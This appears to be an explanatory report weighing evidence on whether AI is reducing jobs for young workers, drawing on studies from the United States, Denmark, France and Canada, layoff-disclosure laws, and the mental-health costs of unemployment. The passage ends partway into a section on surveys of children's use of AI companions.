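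Whether to adjust for education depends on why employers are hiring fewer graduates. If students learned less in online classes during the pandemic and employers became warier of hiring them, graduate employment would fall. Because most graduate jobs are exposed to AI, the fall would be wrongly attributed to AI, and adjusting for education corrects this mistake. But if graduate employment falls because AI is good at exactly what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range. The true effect of AI could still lie below the range, since neither estimate accounts for unmeasured causes.

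In occupations where few workers have degrees, employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, and this split extended to workers up to age 30. Poor university teaching can't easily explain that. Exposure made much less difference in occupations where most workers are graduates.

### A smaller gap in national surveys

The American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, shows a much smaller gap than ADP's records. In the ADP panel, employment of young workers grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, it grew 2 points less, with a confidence interval from 5.5 points less to 1 point more.

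In professional services, information and finance, the gap was similar in the two sources, at 23 points in ADP's data and 21 in the survey. The results differ for education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs for young people did worse than other jobs in the ADP panel but much better in the survey. These sectors employ about 24% of young American workers but only 16% of those in the panel. New payroll clerks are as exposed to AI in school districts as in banks, but seem to have been much more likely to find jobs in school districts. The Census Bureau's recent changes to how it weights survey answers explain some of the difference between the sources, but not all of it.

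The 19% is a fair description of a set of large, mostly private firms, but not an estimate for the whole country. White-collar businesses account for much of the figure.

A fixed panel of firms can't include new companies, but so far start-ups don't seem to be making up for the drop in jobs for young workers. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) describes research in which 10% to 20% more new firms formed in the industries where AI helps founders most, but it reports that payrolls at newly opened workplaces have not yet changed with AI exposure. The ADP results were also similar when the researchers let firms enter and leave the sample.

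### Tests published since September 2026

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied the summer of 2026, the first in which they thought AI use at work might be widespread enough to affect new graduates. They used the monthly household survey to follow people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Graduate unemployment always jumps in June, July and August, so they compared that summer with the previous four, and recent graduates with both older graduates and young people without degrees. They found no significant rise in unemployment in any of these comparisons.

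The official unemployment rate leaves out people who want a job but haven't looked in the past four weeks. Including them added nearly two percentage points to graduates' unemployment rate, but this broader rate also showed no significant rise in 2026. When Fairlie and Wu compared occupations, they found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to remote work.

This is good evidence against a collapse in the graduate job market, but it doesn't contradict the ADP study. If a graduate who wanted to be a market researcher is serving coffee instead, the household survey counts them as employed, while ADP's data show one fewer worker in an exposed occupation. The household survey also includes few recent graduates each month, so it could miss a modest effect.

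Other recent results are also mixed. An October analysis by Yale University's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. The Danish registers in the next section show no effect on pay or hours.

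The ADP series now continues monthly. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026), Nela Richardson of ADP Research reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 34th consecutive month of decline. The dashboard also shows that among home health aides, whose work has little exposure to AI, employment is growing faster for 22- to 25-year-olds than for any other age group.

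## Danish registers: wide adoption, no change in pay or hours

American payroll records show which occupations are taking on fewer young people, but not which employers use AI. Danish data cover both. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked 25,000 people about AI at work and linked their answers to official records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbot users' pay and hours had changed no differently from those of similar people who didn't use chatbots. Early-career jobs had become scarcer in several occupations exposed to AI, as in the United States, but the decline was no greater at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

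The records stop in December 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since then. The method is still useful because it tests something the American study could only infer.

### Who answered, and what the records add

Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, can write to every Dane through a digital mailbox. In late 2023 and again in late 2024, the researchers used it to invite 115,000 people to a survey. The invitees worked in eleven occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists, office clerks, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 gave complete answers each time. The team picked workplaces at random and invited everyone there in the relevant occupation. The 2024 answers cover 7,000 workplaces.

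Only about a fifth of those invited answered, and AI enthusiasts might have been more likely to reply. To check for this bias, the researchers randomly varied the reward for taking part, which shows whether people who need more persuading give different answers. The check supported their results.

Each month, Danish tax authorities record the pay, hours, occupation and employer for every job. The records don't depend on anyone's memory, and researchers can use them to follow people who change jobs. Danish employers can hire and dismiss staff about as cheaply as American ones, so strict labour law is not an obvious explanation for unchanged pay and hours.

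According to the workers, about 43% of employers encouraged chatbots, 21% allowed them and 6% banned them. Where employers took no steps, 41% of workers had used a chatbot for work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged use, bought a business version and trained their staff, 93% had used one and 28% used one daily.

Within an occupation, characteristics such as a firm's age, size and productivity explained only 1.3% of the variation in whether employers encouraged chatbot use. That helps the comparison between employers that encouraged it and those that didn't, because many similar firms made different choices.

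### Comparing users with non-users

Humlum and Vestergaard began by comparing people in the same occupation, adjusting for age, sex and experience. Chatbot users earned 9% more than non-users if their employers encouraged chatbot use, and 4% more if they didn't. But they were not earning more because they used AI.

The researchers then checked the same people's earnings before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and found that the gap already existed. Suppose a marketing worker who now uses chatbots earned 40,000 kroner a month before ChatGPT, and a similar worker who doesn't use them earned 38,000. By December 2024 they earn 42,000 and 39,900. The user still earns about 5% more, but both got a 5% raise, so difference-in-differences puts the effect of chatbots at zero.

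This assumes that the two workers' pay would have grown equally fast without AI. Users' pay had been growing slightly faster before ChatGPT, so the main estimates subtract that earlier trend. An ambitious person might also both take up AI and be due a promotion, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the differences in use that came from employers' policies, and found the same result.

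### What "ruling out effects larger than 2%" means

The estimated effect on pay was close to zero, and the confidence interval excluded average gains or losses of more than 2%, which is 800 kroner a month for someone earning 40,000. A smaller effect is still possible.

The limit applies to averages. Individual pay changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, so some users could have gained a lot while others lost. The limit also covers only the difference between users and non-users, so the calculation would still give zero if AI had cut everyone's pay by 5%.

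Whether 2% is a tight limit depends on how big an effect we would expect. Some workers said that chatbots saved them more than an hour a day, and an hour is about 13% of a typical Danish working day. If employers had passed on half of that gain in pay, these workers' pay would have risen by 6% or 7%. The researchers detected no rise even in this group. The test is weaker for the average user. If chatbots made people 3% more productive and employers passed on half of the gain, pay would rise by 1.5%, which the study could not distinguish from zero.

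When the researchers asked directly, 97.7% of users said chatbots hadn't affected their earnings. Users may overestimate the time they save, or accept the same pay because the work has become easier. The researchers couldn't check whether firms that encouraged chatbot use produced more, because the firms' financial records ran only to 2022.

### What did change

Most users (85%) put the time they saved into other tasks, and fewer than one in ten took more breaks or leisure. Chatbots also created entirely new tasks for about 8% of users whose employers had taken no steps, and for 17% or 18% of those whose employers had. Around a quarter of these new tasks involved fitting AI into the workplace, such as writing a policy on its use, and about a third involved checking AI's output or compliance. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work from AI, mostly dealing with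 pupils' use of it.

Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Between November 2022 and December 2024, the hours they worked in their latest occupation rose by about 4% of a full-time job more than non-users' hours did, which is roughly equivalent to four more people in every hundred switching. Many moved into IT support or clerical work, which don't require a licence or a specific degree. The earnings of switchers who used chatbots grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers.

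*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary from RFBerlin, the institute that published the paper, presents this as a hint that AI may help people into better jobs. That may be right, but the 12 points don't measure AI's effect. People often change occupation because they are offered more money, and the comparison is with all other workers instead of with switchers who didn't use AI. It is also unclear whether the AI use came before the job change. A new IT support worker may use a chatbot because she doesn't know the systems yet.

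### Could the comparison miss lost jobs?

The survey reached only people who were already working in the eleven occupations in June 2024, so it missed graduates who couldn't get a job in any of them. The researchers partly solved this by using the registers to count everyone employed at each workplace, which would reveal slower hiring. Total hours changed by the same amount at workplaces that encouraged chatbots as at other workplaces, again to within 2%. The change in the share of early-career workers was also the same, to within a third of a percentage point.

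That second limit is less reassuring than it sounds, because early-career workers made up only about 8% of staff in these occupations. Their share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. If encouragement had reduced their share by a third of a point at 43% of workplaces, it would account for 0.14 points of that fall, or nearly a quarter.

People at the other workplaces used AI too, and daily use was perhaps 10 to 20 percentage points higher where employers encouraged it. If junior jobs disappeared in proportion to daily use, the same limit would allow a loss of roughly 1.5 to 3 points out of 8 at a workplace where everybody used AI every day.

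A more basic problem is that AI may change a whole occupation at once, including at firms that don't encourage chatbots. For example, suppose five of ten law firms encourage chatbots, but the partners at all ten read that AI will soon do junior research, and each firm hires two trainees instead of three. Ten jobs would be lost, but comparing the two groups of firms would show no difference.

Economists call this the "missing intercept" problem, and Humlum and Vestergaard checked for it in several ways. The eleven occupations together kept a stable 20% of all Danish hours and earnings. This is good evidence against large overall losses, but growth in senior jobs could have hidden a fall in junior ones. The researchers also used a labour-market model in which firms that adopt AI affect other firms only if they change their own pay or hiring. The law firms in the example don't fit that model,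 because they are reacting to what they expect from AI. The researchers mention such hiring freezes and the wider economy as possible causes of the decline.

### Squaring Denmark with the American records

Neither the Danish nor the American studies found widespread job losses or much change in pay, and both found fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI. Their conclusions differ on whether AI is the reason.

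Timing accounts for some of the disagreement. The American decline within firms became significant only in 2024, the last year in the Danish records, and the gap between occupations has since widened to 19%. In late 2024, people mostly used chatbots to draft, summarise and answer questions. AI agents that can carry out long tasks alone, such as fixing a fault across a large program, spread later, so an employer deciding in 2026 whether to hire a junior developer is considering a very different product.

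The Danish study compared workplaces within an occupation, so a general slump in office work can't show up as an effect of AI, as it might in the American study. But this comparison also misses any effect of AI that reached every employer.

Another American study, like the Danish research, compared firms that adopted AI with firms that did not, but reached the opposite conclusion. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025) used résumés and job advertisements covering nearly 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopting firms fell sharply relative to other firms, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors, while senior employment kept rising.

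The findings probably conflict partly because the studies define adopters differently. A firm that recruits an AI integrator is much more committed to AI than one that lets its staff use ChatGPT. But firms that recruit integrators may be unusual, since many could be technology companies that hired too many people during the pandemic. The fall also began within months of ChatGPT's release, which is early for a new tool to have replaced anyone.

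Firms also adopt AI for different reasons. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, found that firms using AI for research and innovation tended to add staff, while those using it to cut labour costs hired less and laid off more. An average across all adopters could be close to zero even if both effects were large. Denmark may not be typical of its region. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes a Swedish study that attributes part of young people's difficulty in finding work to AI, particularly in software development and customer service.

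### France: fewer hires and fewer departures

In October 2026, the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris published results covering the period up to March 2026, more than a year after the Danish data end. Bergeaud and colleagues combined official records of hires and departures with a survey of firms' AI use. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, they scored occupations' exposure to AI by having a language model judge which tasks AI could do, taking into account the expertise, physical presence and human contact required. Translators, journalists and market analysts were among the most exposed.

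After November 2022, permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The drop in the exposed occupations amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) also reports that the gap between the two groups of occupations shrinks with age, as it does in the United States.

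The number of permanent contracts ending in the same age group also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed. If 100 young people joined one of the most exposed occupations each year and 100 left, these changes would mean 72 joining and 77 leaving, a net loss of five young workers a year. If departures had not fallen, the loss would be 28.

The falls in hiring and departures may also reinforce each other. When a translator moves from one agency to another, the records show a departure and a hire, and the agency she leaves may advertise her old post. If people stop moving because they are nervous about the market, hiring falls without anyone losing a job. The 75,000 missing hires therefore don't mean that 75,000 people are out of work. But a graduate needs somebody to leave or a firm to grow, so people without jobs are hurt most when workers stop moving.

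When the researchers compared firms instead of occupations, total employment at firms that reported intensive AI use didn't differ significantly from employment at other firms. France therefore shows the American pattern across occupations and the Danish pattern across firms, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare rather than from differences between countries. The firm-level result covers staff of all ages, though, so jobs could have shifted from junior to senior workers without changing the total.

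Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms, carried out early in 2026. Among firms with 20 or more employees, 67% used generative AI, but only 31% of those users, or about one in five firms of that size, had seen productivity gains. Over the next three years, firms expected larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment.

### Canada: hiring fell more in jobs less exposed to AI

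Statistics Canada studied labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026 and found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Young Canadians are finding it harder to get jobs, but the pattern is the reverse of the French one.

| Young workers since November 2022 | Jobs most exposed or open to replacement by AI | Jobs least exposed to AI |
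|---|---|---|
| France, ages 21 to 29, permanent hires | Down 28% | Down 7.5% |
| Canada, ages 15 to 29, hiring rate | From 3.2% to 3.0% (down 6%) | From 4.0% to 3.3% (down 18%) |

The Canadian category includes jobs such as data entry, where AI could replace a person. In coding-intensive jobs, the hiring rate fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, said firms may simply have been correcting for over-hiring.

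Canada's less exposed jobs are a poor comparison if something other than AI was hurting them. Mehdi lists American tariffs, changes in immigration and rapid population growth among the other influences. If tariffs led factories to hire fewer young people and AI caused an equal fall in offices, the comparison would show no effect from AI. Critics of the American payroll study worry about the opposite bias, because high interest rates may have hurt office jobs most. The two studies also cover different age groups, and many Canadians aged 15 to 29 are students working in shops and restaurants. The Canadian results are good evidence that something other than AI is making it harder for young people to find work, but weaker evidence that AI has no effect.

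### National productivity and labour's share of income

If AI were transforming work, its effects might appear in national totals. US output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the same quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year that share falls below half since records began in 1929 (International Business Times, 2026, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*).

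A useful AI effect could easily go unnoticed in the productivity figure. If four workers in ten used AI and it made them 5% more productive, output per hour across the economy would rise by 2%. Over four years, that is half a percentage point a year, and productivity growth often varies by more than this for other reasons. Early adoption can even lower measured productivity, because firms pay people to train colleagues and write policies before the benefits arrive. The Danish workers' new tasks were of this kind. Brookings notes that earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data.

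Labour's share of income falls when pay per hour grows more slowly than output per hour. If output per hour rises by 2% and pay by 1%, a share of 50% becomes about 49.5%. So if AI made workers more productive and their pay didn't change, as may have happened in Denmark, labour's share would fall even if no one lost a job.

A few very profitable companies can also lower labour's share of income, even while most workers' pay keeps pace with what they produce. Gross domestic income includes the wear and tear on buildings and equipment, and the chips in data centres lose their value quickly. The boom in building data centres could therefore lower labour's share even if no employer used AI to replace workers.

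Figures for a single industry are a little more informative. France's statistics office, Insee (2026), reports that in both France and the United States, employment in computer programming has fallen over the past two years while the value the industry adds has risen. This could be because firms are replacing programmers with AI or because they are cutting staff after a hiring boom. To tell which, a statistics office would need to know which firms use AI and what they use it for. Denmark could find out by repeating its survey and linking the answers to the records for 2025 and 2026.

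## Counting layoffs caused by AI, and what job loss costs beyond pay

Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers giving notice of a mass layoff whether they are replacing people with AI. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none attributed the layoffs to technology. A private firm that tracks layoff announcements has counted more than 140,000 American job cuts attributed to AI in 2026. Neither number is a good measure of how many jobs AI has replaced, and both leave out young people who never get a first job.

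The number of layoffs caused by AI matters because people lose more than pay when they lose a job. There is good evidence that unemployment harms mental health, and some evidence that it isolates people.

### New York's checkbox

New York's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to give 90 days' notice of a closure or mass layoff. In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed adding a question about AI, a change that Bloomberg's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) describes as the first of its kind in the country. Employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers who tick it must also name the technology, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026).

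In February, HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reported that no company had ticked the box for AI. The companies that filed notices included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which have talked about adopting AI tools. National Law Review reported the same result in May. In December, Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) still gave the count as zero, but only for the first year, so a company may have ticked the box since.

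The zero could be accurate. Employers gave other reasons, such as economic conditions, bankruptcy, the end of a contract or a move. But employers can also easily answer "no" in good faith, because the state changed the form without changing the law. Nothing defines "automation" or explains whether AI must be the only cause or can be one of several. Employment lawyers Gutstein and Uddin call the checkbox mandatory in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* (2025), while National Law Review suggests that employers may be unsure whether they have to answer.

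Firms also have reasons to hide AI's role in layoffs. Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) quotes the company's chief executive, Sarah Rodehorst, on the "real reputational risk" of blaming AI for a layoff. But investors may like to hear that AI was the cause. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, cut its staff from about 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 and credited AI in a letter to shareholders. A firm's explanation therefore depends partly on whether it is addressing shareholders or the local press.

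### Job losses that need no notice

Even if every employer were honest, the notices would miss many layoffs, because the law covers only large ones. Gutstein and Uddin explain that a mass layoff means at least 25 full-time employees who make up at least a third of the staff at a site, or at least 250 whatever the share. An insurer that replaced 60 of the 300 people in one office with software wouldn't have to file a notice, because 60 is only a fifth of the staff there.

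TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reports a claim by the nurses' union that Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 nurses because of an AI-powered system. If the union is right, this is the kind of layoff the state wanted to know about, but it looks too small to count because the threshold is 25.

The bigger gap in layoff counts is reduced hiring, because a firm that used to take on ten trainees a year and now takes on six has no layoffs to report.

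### What the private tallies count

The best-known tally comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. It counts the job cuts employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers announced 692,510 cuts from January to November 2026, down 41% from a year earlier (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Giella reports that they cited AI for 142,393 of these, or 21%, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. In November alone the share was 28%, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

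| Source | What it counts | Share attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| New York notices, first year | Companies giving notice of mass layoffs | None |
| Challenger, January to November 2026 | Jobs that employers said they would cut | 21% |
| SkillSyncer, to 1 July 2026 | Layoff events, whatever their size | 56% |
| Gallup, June 2026 | Laid-off workers who named AI as the main reason | 1% |

The last two figures come from National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). SkillSyncer used a loose standard, counting any event where the employer mentioned AI or automation as a contributing cause. Workers may not know why they lost their jobs, and Gallup noted that its 1% figure may miss restructurings that AI made possible.

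American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in a typical month, mostly without an announcement. Challenger's AI figure works out at about 13,000 a month, or less than 1% of that. Announcements come mainly from large companies, so the 21% of announced cuts attributed to AI can be consistent with 1% of laid-off workers blaming it.

An announced cut isn't yet a lost job, though news reports often describe the monthly total of announced cuts as jobs "shed". Blumenfeld notes that Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and a firm can do much of that by not replacing people who leave. According to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), official figures for November show unemployment of 4% and a net loss of 6,000 jobs, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but these figures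 don't show whether AI was a cause.

The rise in AI's share of job cuts since 2025 could mean that AI is replacing more people or that more firms are willing to say so. One useful test is whether an employer can name the work that has changed. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and Lightcast, a company that analyses job advertisements, want employers' plans to name that work. In June, Oracle told the US financial regulator that adopting AI had led to reductions in its workforce, which had fallen by about 21,000 in a year. This was stronger evidence than most, because companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors in such statements, but Oracle didn't say how much of the fall was due to AI.

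### Bills that would require more

New York's legislature passed a more ambitious measure in June 2026, the AI Labor Information Act. Companies with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded ones, would report each year how many people they had displaced or hired because of AI and how many hours they had cut or added. They would also count posts left unfilled because of AI, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), which would begin to fill the gap in hiring data. Companies could be fined $500 a day for late reports, though the state could waive the fine if they reported within 90 days of a warning, according to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*.

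By late August, Hochul had not signed the bill and its sponsors were still campaigning for her signature. She has until the end of the year to decide. A state commission on AI and work was also preparing recommendations for her in October, according to *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (Browne, 2026).

The main objection is that firms can't answer the question. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told National Law Review that employers' answers would be inconsistent because most AI tools raise productivity instead of directly replacing workers.

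The number of layoffs attributed to AI can depend on how a manager counts them. Suppose a call centre has 100 staff who each handle 50 calls a day. AI raises that to 60, and in the same year the number of calls falls by a tenth, from 5,000 a day to 4,500. The centre now needs 75 people. If the manager first subtracts the 10 jobs lost to the fall in calls, AI eliminated 15 jobs. If she starts with AI, it eliminated about 17. And since the bill covers jobs lost "in whole or in part" because of AI, she could reasonably report 25. But she could easily report how many people she employed and hired in each occupation and which AI tools they used. A statistics office could then compare firms, as the Danish researchers did, without asking managers to judge the cause.

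The federal proposal has made less progress. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. Under the bill, companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Neither chamber has passed it. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

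Other states have copied New York's approach. Since October, Connecticut has required employers to state in their layoff notices whether AI or other technology is connected to the cuts. California's Senate Bill 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September, requires extra disclosure when AI causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. But Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the bill does not change the size thresholds or penalties, so small layoffs will still go uncounted. California will also publish quarterly totals and study AI's effect on hiring, which may be more useful than the notices. Giella gives July 2027 as the start date, though reports differ.

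### What a job provides besides pay

In the early 1930s, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and two colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. Almost everyone was out of work and had far more free time. But they took less part in clubs and borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging.

Jahoda later explained this in *Employment and Unemployment* (1982). She argued that people work for money but that a job also gives them five other things, usually without their noticing:

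- a structure to the day and week
- regular contact with people outside the family
- a share in a purpose larger than their own
- status and an identity
- a reason to be active

When a payroll clerk loses her job, benefits and savings may replace most of her income for a while. But her day no longer has a fixed start, and she stops seeing the colleague she has had lunch with for six years. By the definitions used here, she has become more isolated, and she will be lonelier if she misses that contact.

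The psychologist David Fryer disagreed with Jahoda. He thought unemployment hurts mainly because people have little money and can't plan their lives. If he is right, generous benefits should prevent most of the harm.

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a randomised trial among 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. Some got paid work, some got the same amount of money without working, and the rest got neither. Work improved well-being much more than money alone, and 66% of the workers were willing to keep working for a time without pay. The result supports Jahoda, though the effect would probably be smaller in Albany or Lyon, because people in a refugee camp have very little else to do.

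### How much unemployment harms mental health

*Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined 237 studies that compared people at one point in time and 87 that followed them over time. Unemployed people were on average 0.51 SD more distressed than employed people, so the typical unemployed person was more distressed than about 70% of those with jobs. About 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, against 16% of employed people. The difference was larger among men and manual workers. It was also larger in countries with weak protection for the unemployed, which fits Fryer's view that money matters too.

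In the larger randomised trials, chatbots changed loneliness by around a tenth of a standard deviation or less. The 0.51, however, is a gap between people with and without work. Some people lose jobs because they are depressed, and depressed people may take longer to find new ones.

In studies that followed people over time, distress rose after they lost their jobs and fell when they found new ones. Paul and Moser also found that distressed people were more likely to become and stay unemployed, but this effect was weak.

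Plant closures offer a better test, because cheerful and depressed workers alike lose their jobs. Researchers compare everyone who worked at the factory with similar people at factories that stayed open. They should include those who quickly found new jobs, for the same reason that a randomised trial includes people who never opened the app. The method is imperfect because some workers leave when they expect a closure, and a closure can hurt a whole town.

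Most closure studies find harm, but some don't. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) followed long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their firms shrank sharply. Their death rates were 50% to 100% higher than expected in the following year, and still 10% to 15% higher two decades later. Schmitz (2011) and Marcus (2013) both studied closures in Germany using the same national survey. Schmitz found no effect on health, including mental health. Marcus found that mental health worsened, almost as much for spouses as for the people who had lost their jobs. The survey includes relatively few people who lost jobs to closures, so modest differences in method can change the result.

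The evidence on loneliness is more limited. *Does unemployment lead to greater levels of loneliness?* (Morrish and Medina-Lara, 2021) reviewed 37 studies and found that unemployed people were at least 40% more likely to report loneliness. If 10% of employed people were lonely, at least 14% of unemployed people would be. But most of the studies surveyed people only once, so the link may partly reflect lonely people finding it harder to get or keep a job.

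There is a stronger test of whether job loss isolates people. Kunze and Suppa (2017), in *Bowling alone or bowling at all?*, used German plant closures and found that, as Jahoda saw in Marienthal, people who became unemployed took less part in social activities, in some cases for years.

### People who never get the job

The evidence on AI so far is mostly about young people who aren't being hired, and we can't learn what happens to them from plant closures, which affect people who already have jobs. Young people who are never hired have no colleagues to lose, but they miss out on the friends they would have made at work, at an age when many people are losing touch with friends from school and university.

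*Unemployment and mental health scarring during the life course* (Strandh et al., 2014) followed about a thousand pupils from a town in northern Sweden from age 16 to 42. Those who had been unemployed between 18 and 21 had worse mental health at 21, 30 and 42. A single later spell of unemployment didn't have the same lasting link with mental health. The study adjusted for mental health at 16, but part of the link may still reflect other differences between the teenagers who became unemployed and those who didn't.

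The main reason for caution is that American payroll records suggest most of the people who would otherwise have been hired into exposed occupations found work in less exposed ones. A graduate who serves coffee instead of preparing accounts still has shifts, colleagues and regular customers. She may have lost status and future pay, but she may well have more contact with people than she would in an office.

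Suppose 100 graduates miss out on office jobs, 80 find other work and 20 are unemployed. If unemployment worsens those 20 people's mental health by 0.51 standard deviations and the other 80 are unaffected, the average harm is about 0.1 standard deviations. A government that applied the 0.51 to all 100 would overstate the harm fivefold, while one that looked only at the average would miss that the harm is concentrated in 20 people. To avoid both errors, it needs to know what happened to the graduates who weren't hired, which layoff notices don't record.

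### Policy responses and the evidence each one needs

**Reporting duties** need the least evidence to justify them, because their purpose is to produce evidence. A government only has to show that existing counts are poor, as New York has done. The reports should cover hiring as well as layoffs.

**Retraining** makes sense if the lost jobs aren't coming back and other occupations are short of people, so the case for it depends partly on whether AI or interest rates caused the drop in hiring. A government also needs evidence that the training works. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition. Some officials approved more applications than others, so whether a worker got help depended partly on chance. Workers who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but the yearly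 gain had faded by the end. Subsidised first jobs might do more for graduates who have the training but lack experience.

A bill proposed in New York, the Automation Displacement Protection Act, would require employers to give workers whose jobs AI eliminated 90 days of continued work or equivalent wages, or a place on a retraining programme.

**Wage insurance** tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. The trade programme offered it to workers over 50, covering half the difference for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just above and just below the age limit. Those who could get it went back to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and the programme paid for itself. The sign that it is needed would be experienced workers losing jobs and accepting lower pay, which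 the payroll records don't yet show on a large scale. Wage insurance doesn't help graduates who have no previous wage to insure. Governments should offer it whatever the cause of the layoff, because requiring workers to prove that AI was responsible would run into the same problem as New York's form.

**Jobs for the unemployed** are the most direct response if Jahoda is right. In 2020 Austria began offering a guaranteed job to every long-term unemployed person in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2022) used a lottery to decide who started first, and found that the jobs improved people's income, social contact, sense of shared purpose and daily structure. The trial covered one small town, and most participants would have found it much harder to get a job than a new graduate would. A rise in long-term unemployment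 would justify a larger trial.

**Taxes on automation** need the most evidence. A government would have to show that AI is destroying jobs faster than it creates them, and that the tax would save more than it cost in lost productivity. Senator Michelle Hinchey, the sponsor of New York's reporting bill, told National Law Review that she dropped a tax on firms that replaced workers with AI because she couldn't say clearly enough where the money would go. A tax that relied on employers' declarations would also give them a financial reason, as well as a reputational one, not to report AI layoffs. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, argue that America taxes labour much more heavily than equipment and software. Narrowing that gap would discourage automation that is worthwhile only for tax reasons, without anyone having to decide which layoffs AI caused.

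## Counting the children who use AI companions

Before a government restricts AI companions for children, it needs to know how many children use them, and published figures range from 8% to 72%. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) found that 72% of American teenagers had used one. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a report from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, put the figure for Australian children at 8%. In November 2026 the polling company Gallup reported that 33% of young people in 16 countries used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

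Most of the spread comes from a single decision, which is whether a teenager who confides in ChatGPT counts as using a companion.

### What each survey asked

Robb and Mann wrote their report for Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families on technology and recommends that nobody under 18 use AI companions. The teenagers first read a definition of companions as something like digital friends, designed for conversations that feel personal, with Character.AI and Replika named. Under the definition, using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count too, but homework helpers didn't. The survey then asked, "How often do you interact with AI companions?" The 72% is everyone who didn't answer "never".

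The Australian researchers showed children a list of apps and asked which they had ever used, but didn't ask whether they had an AI companion. The researchers then classified the apps by how companies market them, so Character.AI counted as a companion and ChatGPT as an assistant, however the child used them.

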